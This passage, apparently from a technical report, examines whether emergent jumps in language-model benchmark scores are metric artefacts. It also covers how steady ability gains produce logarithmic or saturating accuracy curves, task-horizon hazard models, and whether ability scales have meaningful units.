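The researchers then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct probabilities (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, performance jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a sequence was right.

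The image experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump. They can't show that every reported jump had this cause, and the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

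### Does performance per token improve smoothly?

Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this premise. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, loss on the right answers improved with size among small models, even though their scores stayed near chance. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the size where scores rose sharply, so the scoring may not fully explain those jumps.

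Loss on the right answer also leaves out the wrong options, which affect accuracy. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), by Xia and colleagues, compared 12 BIG-bench tasks that had steady curves with 6 that had breakthroughs. Performance on the breakthrough tasks rose sharply once the model's perplexity on general text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. The gap between the right and wrong options also began to widen at that point in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters.

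Average loss can also hide abrupt learning. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language consists of many separate skills, which networks learn one by one. If a network learns 1,000 skills, each suddenly, its average loss falls in 1,000 small steps and looks smooth. Accuracy on a task that needs one skill can still jump. Schaeffer and colleagues discussed this hypothesis and accepted that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

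In one experiment, the loss itself changed abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, a measure that reflects small improvements.

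### Do the jumps depend on harsh metrics?

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If nine tasks in ten used exact string match or multiple choice grade, about nine jumps in ten would appear under those metrics even if the metrics had no effect. A fairer comparison would score the same answers two ways, as the arithmetic and LaMDA experiments did.

Wei and colleagues made such a comparison on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers and found jumps under every metric, including several that give partial credit. The 2025 survey concludes that some abilities appear abruptly whatever the metric. Its examples are modified arithmetic, the periodic table, French-to-English translation and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

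This list is less persuasive than it looks. Wei and colleagues' own appendix puts the periodic table task among those that improved smoothly. The evidence on translation uses BLEU, a metric that compares runs of one to four words in the model's answer with a reference answer. Partial credit helps to show gradual progress only if the credit also rises gradually, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU changes abruptly. For example, a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

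The survey also criticises token edit distance. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of how well a model adds, though it can still show whether larger models get more of the digits right.

Another objection is that the jump in arithmetic is still there. According to the survey, accuracy on the longer answers went from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues made the rise look smoother by using a logarithmic axis. The rise was steep, but if errors are independent, going from 10% to 95% on a five-token answer requires success per token to go from 63% to 99%. Someone who had tracked accuracy on individual tokens would have had a good chance of predicting the rise.

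Users often care about the harsh metric, because an almost correct sum or program may be useless to them. A model can therefore become useful quite suddenly even if its ability grows steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want. But a sudden rise in usefulness doesn't show that something sudden happened inside the model. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) avoids this inference by defining emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt taken together.

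### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps by plotting scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes but equal loss got about the same scores.

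On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. To check whether the accuracy metric had created the threshold, the researchers also measured the average probability that the models gave to the right option on MMLU and C-Eval, which stayed flat until about the same loss.

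The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this didn't mean the models were getting better at answering the questions. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 100%, and another always gives each of four options 25%. Neither model's answer depends on the question. If each option is right equally often, the first model has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second has 0.75, where lower is better. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

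This weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated the score that uniform guessing would get on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. They had to assume that the plotted scores were divided by the number of options. If they are right, the smooth improvement in the smaller models was mostly in confidence, and the ability to tell right options from wrong ones appeared only in the largest model.

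Scores climbed gradually after the threshold at 2.2, so it is not a steep jump. It may not be a true threshold either, because average probability has the same floor as accuracy. A model that knows 2% of the answers and spreads its probability evenly on the rest averages 26.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 25% on a chart. Harder questions would then appear to have a threshold because models start to solve them later. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains why only four datasets showed one.

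Their finding shows that scores alone can give little warning of a jump. A forecaster who had only the MMLU results from models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen a flat line. But 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level, because losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers aren't comparable.

### One training run or many

Most charts of emergence use one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same network many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its initial parameters and the order of its training data.

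In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others almost always failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped at the size where success became more common than failure.

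A single run at each size can easily hide this gradual change. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily across five sizes:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |

The average score rises by 17 points with each step up in model size. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and a 41% chance of seeing scores go up and down. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, one random seed gave a sudden rise and another gave an almost straight line.

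The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, so harsh scoring didn't create them. The clusters also appeared suddenly as the number of layers increased. No network with one or two layers learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. The researchers interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity that the method requires. Most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger, so reading the minimum from the jump on an ordinary chart would have overestimated it.

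This is another possible explanation for scores that get worse before they get better. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of network widths because fewer runs succeeded as networks became wider, although the successful runs kept improving throughout.

#### Language tasks

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters on language tasks. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news mixed with MMLU questions, using up to 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, depending on the seed, while the larger model scored about 25% or more every time. Loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters (a statistical test rejected a single cluster, p < 0.001), while loss on the training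 text formed one.

This jump came largely from learning the answer format. Guessing alone would have earned about 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to give valid answers. Zhao and colleagues believe that learning the multiple-choice format drives the jumps on MMLU more generally. If so, a sudden rise on MMLU can reflect a real change in a model's behavior without a sudden gain in knowledge.

Their grammar experiment is a clearer case of learning a rule. Networks had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. The simpler rule can produce errors such as "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On new sentences that distinguished the two rules, most three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and a few scored 0% because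 they had learned the simpler rule.

According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a much larger survey of existing models by Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp jumps. The survey covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and scores changed gradually with model size on every benchmark. This is good evidence that there is no single size at which all models jump on these tests. It is weaker evidence about any one model family, because the average over all families would rise gradually even if each one jumped at a different size.

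### Abrupt learning inside networks

To show that a jump comes from a new mechanism, researchers have to look inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this for Pythia, a family of open language models. It covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each and copies saved throughout training. Attention lets a model draw information from other tokens in the text, and a sparse pattern concentrates on a few of them. Abilities appeared sharply, and at unpredictable moments, when the model learned the attention patterns the task relied on.

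The same model can thus have a smooth loss curve and an abrupt internal change. The result also fits the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because whether a run succeeds depends on whether it has learned the necessary pattern. However, the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. A frontier model may learn so many patterns, and so many ways to solve a task, that no single one causes a visible jump.

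Research on grokking provides further evidence of abrupt learning. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to solve new ones. Earlier examples mostly used artificial problems such as modular arithmetic, but the 2025 survey reports that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on real-world questions that require combining several facts. They did this by adding more facts to the training data.

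### Telling an artefact from a real change

An analyst who sees a sudden rise can test for its cause in several ways:

| Test | Result if the scoring caused the jump | Result if the model changed abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Plot log-odds for each item | Log-odds rise in a straight line with ability | Log-odds on related items leave the line together |
| Add questions or attempts | Weaker models succeed at a low but rising rate | Weaker models still fail |
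| Give partial credit | Partial scores improve before the jump | Partial scores stay at the level of guessing |
| Repeat training with new seeds | Runs form one cluster that moves upwards | Runs form separate clusters |
| Look inside the network | No new mechanism appears at the jump | A new mechanism appears, and disabling it removes the ability |

For the log-odds test, the analyst should estimate ability from other benchmarks, because an estimate based on the same items would include the jump. Each item also needs many attempts, especially when successes are rare. With 100 attempts, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.7 at 2%. More attempts can't prove that an ability is absent, since 3,000 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 0.1%.

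Partial credit needs a baseline, as the Brier score shows, and repeated training needs enough runs. If one run in ten succeeds, 20 runs have an 88% chance of at least one success. The last test gives the most direct evidence of a new mechanism, but researchers have seldom applied it. The 2025 survey notes that most of the 137 emergent abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested in this way.

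The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores does not qualify as an abrupt change in the models, because larger tests and partial credit both showed steady improvement, although only across four models. Anyone who needed correct sums would still have seen a steep rise. It is unclear whether LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks were abrupt changes, because the smoother scores may reflect changes in confidence. Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU that remains under one partial-credit measure, but it marks the start of a gradual climb and may come from the minimum score set by guessing or from models learning the answer format.

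The claims of sudden jumps that pass the tests more convincingly concern adding longer numbers, choosing a grammatical rule and giving answers in a valid format. In each case, results from repeated training runs still fell into clusters when measured with a continuous score. The Pythia study adds evidence of an internal cause, and Gu and colleagues found thresholds for memorising facts in the loss itself. The models in the repeated-run experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Training a frontier model dozens of times would cost far too much, so analysts have to rely mainly on the other tests for the largest models.

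## How steady ability gains come to look logarithmic

Steady gains in ability can make accuracy jump on a test whose questions are similarly difficult. When the questions range widely in difficulty, the same gains raise accuracy slowly, and more slowly still as scores approach the maximum. People often call this pattern evidence of diminishing returns, but that phrase can mean three different claims.

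### Three meanings of diminishing returns

Each extra unit of compute may add less ability than the one before, progress per year may be slowing, or further gains in ability may be worth less to users.

A hypothetical company shows how compute, ability and product value can grow at different rates. Each year it uses ten times as much compute as the year before, each tenfold increase adds one unit of ability, and each unit of ability triples the value of its product.

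| Year | Compute | Ability | Ability gained per extra unit of compute | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.0011 | 27 |

Each unit of compute adds far less ability every year, yet ability rises at a constant pace and each gain is worth more than the last. If the company only doubled its compute in year 5, ability would rise by 0.3 units instead of 1. Yearly progress would slow even though the relationship between compute and ability had not changed.

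Gains can also become less valuable while ability keeps rising. When a transcription program already gets 99.9% of words right, further improvement helps most users little, however fast it comes.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of compute

A small gain in ability mostly helps a model on items whose difficulty is close to its ability, because it already solves the much easier ones and still fails the much harder ones. The rise in accuracy therefore depends on how many items are near the model's current level. If the difficulties are spread evenly over W units and the model is well inside that range, each unit of ability raises accuracy by about 1/W, and the items' slopes hardly matter.

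Ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, θ ≈ k·ln C + m. Substituting this gives

accuracy ≈ constant + (k/W)·ln C

On benchmark B in the five-model example, W is 10 and each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability, which raises the score by 10 percentage points. On a benchmark with difficulties spread over 20 units, the same increase in compute would raise the score by 5 points.

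The gain from one extra unit of compute is k/(W·C), which halves whenever compute doubles. Going from 1 to 2 units of compute adds 3 points on benchmark B, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. With compute on a linear axis, the curve flattens from the start, long before accuracy nears 100%.

Uneven difficulties can produce a plateau in the middle of the scale. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty −4, half have difficulty 4, and all have slope 1. Models with abilities −1, 0 and 1 would score 48%, 50% and 52%. A model with ability 4 would score 75%, but an observer who saw only the first three scores might conclude that progress had stalled.

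### Flattening near the ceiling

Once a model's ability approaches the difficulty of the hardest items, it has few items left to improve on. The table extends the benchmark B results beyond the original five models.

| Ability | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.5% | | |
| 3 | 78.7% | 9.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 86.9% | 8.1 | 38% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 6.2 | 47% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 3.8 | 55% |
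| 7 | 98.7% | 1.9 | 59% |

Each additional unit of ability adds fewer points than the last but removes a larger share of the remaining errors. That share approaches 63% as ability rises past the difficulty of the hardest item, because each unit divides the odds of failure on every item by 2.72.

The log-odds scale corrects for much of this. Going from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points and multiplies the odds of success by 11, from 9 to 99. Going from 50% to 92% adds 42 percentage points but multiplies the odds by about the same factor. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, either gain takes about 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about ten months at the recent pace.

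This equality is exact only if a single logistic curve describes the whole benchmark. On benchmark B, going from 50% to 92% takes 4.7 units of ability, and going from 90% to 99% takes 2.8. On average, a point of accuracy still takes almost three times as much ability in the higher range.

#### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling and make scores flatten sooner. Suppose 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, and right answers to those questions are always marked as errors. If a model's true accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its score rises from 86.4% to 95.0%, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds instead of the true 2.4. A further rise in true accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score. An analyst who knows the share of wrong answers in the key can divide the score by 0.96 before calculating log-odds, but near the ceiling a small mistake in that share changes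 the result a lot.

Wrong labels can keep a benchmark's highest achievable score far below 100%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are hard to classify. Two judges looked for wrong labels, and the researchers then counted either the original label or the judges' correction as right. This rescoring could raise scores but not lower them, and the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%. Among the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of the original errors were on images that the judges considered mislabeled.

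Building a benchmark from questions that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels. For example, suppose 2% of the labels in a collection are wrong. If a model fails on 95% of the mislabeled questions and 10% of the others, about 16% of the labels in a benchmark made only from its failures will be wrong.

Errors also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced some wrong labels to uncorrected mistakes in source datasets. Of the items its method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

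### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures saturation across 60 text benchmarks and finds that 29 have a high or very high level. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. The researchers count a value of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

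The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate uncertainty. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 96.0% and 94.6% differ by almost five ordinary standard errors, so the higher-scoring model is almost certainly better at that kind of question. With the square root, the same scores give an index of 0.80, which counts as high saturation. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking changed little.

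The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Five models that all score around 20% can produce a high index. The 29 is therefore best read as the number of benchmarks on which the leading models scored close together, whether or not they had mastered them.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions.

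Some plateaus come from faulty grading. The study cites OpenAI's finding that the tests reject working solutions on many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail.

### From a flat score to a slowdown

Anyone who infers an AI slowdown from a flattening score is assuming that the gains really are shrinking, that a point of accuracy always represents the same amount of ability, and that the benchmark represents AI progress in general.

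Charts sometimes make gains look like they are shrinking when they aren't. Across the last five models in the opening table, the gains on GPQA Diamond grew from 0.4 to 1.4 points, even though the scores look flat. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, so we can't tell from these scores whether progress slowed down or sped up.

The assumption about points fails near the ceiling, as benchmark B shows. It also held up poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where accuracy gains shrank from 35 percentage points to 7.5 while the gain in log-odds per ECI point stayed fairly steady.

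A single benchmark is also a poor guide to AI progress in general, because scores level off on old tests while they climb on new ones. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Looking only at new tests would instead overstate progress, because researchers tend to introduce them when models score low and have the most room to improve.

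Ability scales that combine many tests avoid much of this problem. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 136.6 in September 2024, 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year in both periods.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the question more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicts later models' results. It does this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, progress had accelerated since 2023. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

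WeirdML showed no acceleration. The researchers suggest that its strict limits may explain this, since developers don't train models under conditions like five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. These results contradict the idea of a general slowdown up to early 2026, but progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

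### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can hide progress on long tasks. For all-or-nothing tasks, they use the formula n = ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps a model completes half the time. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps half the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 693. When p is close to 1, n is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

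The next table shows the accuracy a model needs for its task length to double with every release.

| Release | Steps completed half the time | Accuracy per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |

A chart of single-step accuracy would show shrinking gains, and a chart of task length would show exponential growth. Both are consistent with nearly steady gains in ability. The log-odds of getting a step right rise by about 0.7 with each of the last few releases.

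Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models from 2025 could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the per-step accuracy that would produce each result if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
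| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but by a factor of 18 in the length of task they can complete. A test of single steps would need many thousands of questions to tell them apart. However, the task is artificial because the researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, which an agent doing real work has to find.

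#### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task, but in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, errors in the record of earlier turns made further errors more likely. This happened with larger models too. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers inserted more errors.

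The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Removing earlier turns from the record reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its answers didn't fully solve it. For models with this weakness, higher first-step accuracy may extend the length of task they can complete by less than the formula predicts. A model that overcomes it, as the reasoning models did, can complete longer tasks with no change in first-step accuracy.

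### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's software and research tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

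T is the 50% time horizon, and it works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, close to the 19 minutes the formula predicts.

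Because these horizons are fixed fractions of one another, they should all grow at the same rate. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec treats the matching growth of METR's 50% and 80% horizons as a puzzle. Ududec's own formula multiplies the chances of completing each step given success on the earlier ones, so the hazard can change from step to step.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, s:

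success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^s)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if s is 1 and falls during the task if s is below 1. The estimates of s were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, lowering s from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as those from the Weibull curve, so the data provide very little information about the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable.

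#### Falling hazards or mixed tasks

A falling curve can also arise when every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others. For example, half the tasks at every length might have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes.

| Task length in minutes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 73% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 25% |
| Prediction from one constant hazard, fitted at 10 minutes | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

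The average falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts because the agent fails most of the harder tasks early, and nearly all successes at greater lengths come from the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is often impossible to tell the two explanations apart from curves like METR's, and shows how repeated runs can help. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a 20-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a 40-minute task succeeds. In the example above, each chance is 45%. If hazards fall within tasks, the single task that matches two runs of a shorter one is more than twice as long, and if they rise, it is less than twice as long.

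Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For all five leading models in the first data release, the matching length was significantly less than double, which suggests a rising hazard. Results from the second release were mixed and depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, the hazard may rise because longer tasks contain harder steps, rather than because agents get worse as they work. Testing the same task at several lengths would help separate these explanations.

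### Power laws in repeated attempts

A mixture of difficulties also explains why scores climb slowly when a model may try each problem many times. On one problem with success rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. But researchers have found that across whole benchmarks, the failure rate often falls only as a power of n.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues resolved this apparent contradiction in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The model quickly solves the problems with high success rates, so most of the remaining failures come from the few problems it almost never solves. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average chance of failing all n attempts is 1/(n + 1).

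| Attempts | Failure on one problem with a 50% success rate | Average failure with evenly spread success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | about 0 | 1% |

In general, if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then

−ln(average success rate) ≈ constant × n^(−b)

When failures are rare, the left-hand side nearly equals the failure rate. A smaller b means that more problems are nearly impossible and the average success rate climbs more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in attempts implies this pattern of success rates under mild conditions. On 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem while the average followed a power law.

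The result offers a way to estimate b from the spread of single-attempt success rates. In tests on simulated data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the overall curve.

Truong and colleagues use item response theory to calculate p, the chance of solving an item in one attempt, from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. They then apply the formula for repeated attempts. On benchmark B, a model of ability 0 would solve 50% of items with one attempt, 60% with two, 68% with four, 75% with eight and 82% with sixteen. Each doubling of attempts adds 7 to 10 points, so the score rises roughly logarithmically, much as it does when each multiplication of training compute by a given factor adds a fixed number of points.

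### The rising cost of each step

Even if ability rises steadily, each step takes more compute than the last, because each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. In the five-model example, the last model used nine times as much compute as the other four combined.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that this compute requirement matters. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord compares this to brute-force search, in which the compute needed grows rapidly as problems get harder. He adds that better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but haven't changed how steeply the requirement rises from one level to the next.

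The factor of a million is specific to loss, and the compute needed grows at a different rate when the same progress is measured on another scale. In the five-model example, ten times the compute adds one unit of ability and multiplies the odds of success on each step by 2.72. When accuracy per step is high, the longest task a model can complete also becomes about 2.7 times as long. The compute needed then grows exponentially with ability, but only as the 2.3rd power of task length.

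A steep cost limits progress once developers can no longer increase their spending. The essay cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better methods added a threefold gain, for a combined twelvefold gain a year. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, ability would rise 44% as fast (ln 3 / ln 12). Progress might slow further if researchers also need more compute to find better methods.

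In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (early 2026), Tremlett and Ord invited readers to question the argument. Ord expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027, but acknowledged that new ways of using compute might replace the current ones. The steady rise in the ECI up to mid-2026 is compatible with that forecast.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on the value of the gains. In the same discussion, Ben West cited OpenAI figures showing that compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that the growing revenue may have paid for the compute, rather than the compute causing the revenue. West also noted that if a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, doubling the task length can't justify more than doubling the cost, but thought this assumption was too simple.

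Value can also rise abruptly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a projection in which a billion-dollar model would pass about 80% of a benchmark's tasks and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. Users had already exceeded both figures by finding better ways to apply existing models. CSET adds that even small improvements might enable valuable or dangerous capabilities, so a gain that barely moves a benchmark could matter more than all the larger gains before it.

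## Are equal steps on an ability scale equal gains?

When we call AI progress steady, we assume that a unit of ability is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. In the five-model example, ability rose in equal steps from −2 to 2, so any jumps and plateaus had to come from the benchmarks. But researchers chose the formula that produced those units, and another formula can fit the same answers and give different units.

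Scales differ in which comparisons they allow. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as time in minutes, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as long" meaningful. Ability must be measured on at least an interval scale to say that AI progress is speeding up, and on a ratio scale to say that one model is twice as capable as another.

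### Why test answers can't fix the unit

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, discussed this problem in 1975. The proof takes a few lines. Let P(θ) be an item's response curve and let g be any increasing function. Give every model a new ability, θ* = g(θ), and every item a new response curve, P*(x) = P(g⁻¹(x)), where g⁻¹ reverses g. Then

P*(θ*) = P(g⁻¹(g(θ))) = P(θ)

Both scales give every model the same success rate on every item. The probability of the full table of right and wrong answers depends only on those rates, so both scales fit the table equally well. Adding more questions or models wouldn't distinguish the scales, because their predictions would be the same for those too.

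For example, let g(θ) = e^θ. Rasch's formula, P = σ(θ − b), then becomes

P = θ* / (θ* + b*), where b* = e^b

The new formula is as simple as the old one, but success now depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of their difference. Accuracy on benchmark A also rises with ability, so it could serve as a third ability scale. The table shows the five models on all three scales.

| Compute (first model = 1) | θ | e^θ | Accuracy on benchmark A |
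|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| 10 | −1 | 0.37 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.72 | 88.1% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 7.39 | 98.2% |

Successive tenfold increases in compute bring equal gains on the first scale, growing gains on the second, and gains that grow and then shrink on the third.

### What survives a change of scale

Claims about order and success rates hold on every scale. Claims that compare the sizes of separate gains generally don't.

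| Claim | True on every scale? |
|---|---|
| Model Y is more able than model X | Yes |
| Model Y has an 88% chance of solving this item | Yes |
| This small model matches last year's best model | Yes |
| Models that go from 12% to 88% on benchmark A go from 40% to 60% on benchmark B | Yes |
| One company got from X's level to Y's in less time than another | Yes |
| Progress was faster this year than last year | No |
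| The gap between X and Y equals the gap between Y and Z | No |
| Y is twice as capable as X | No |

The fourth row shows that much of the earlier explanation of jumps still holds. Whatever the unit of ability, the same models' scores jump on benchmark A and rise slowly on benchmark B, so at least one of the two shapes must come from the test. Which one shows the true pace depends on the unit used to measure ability.

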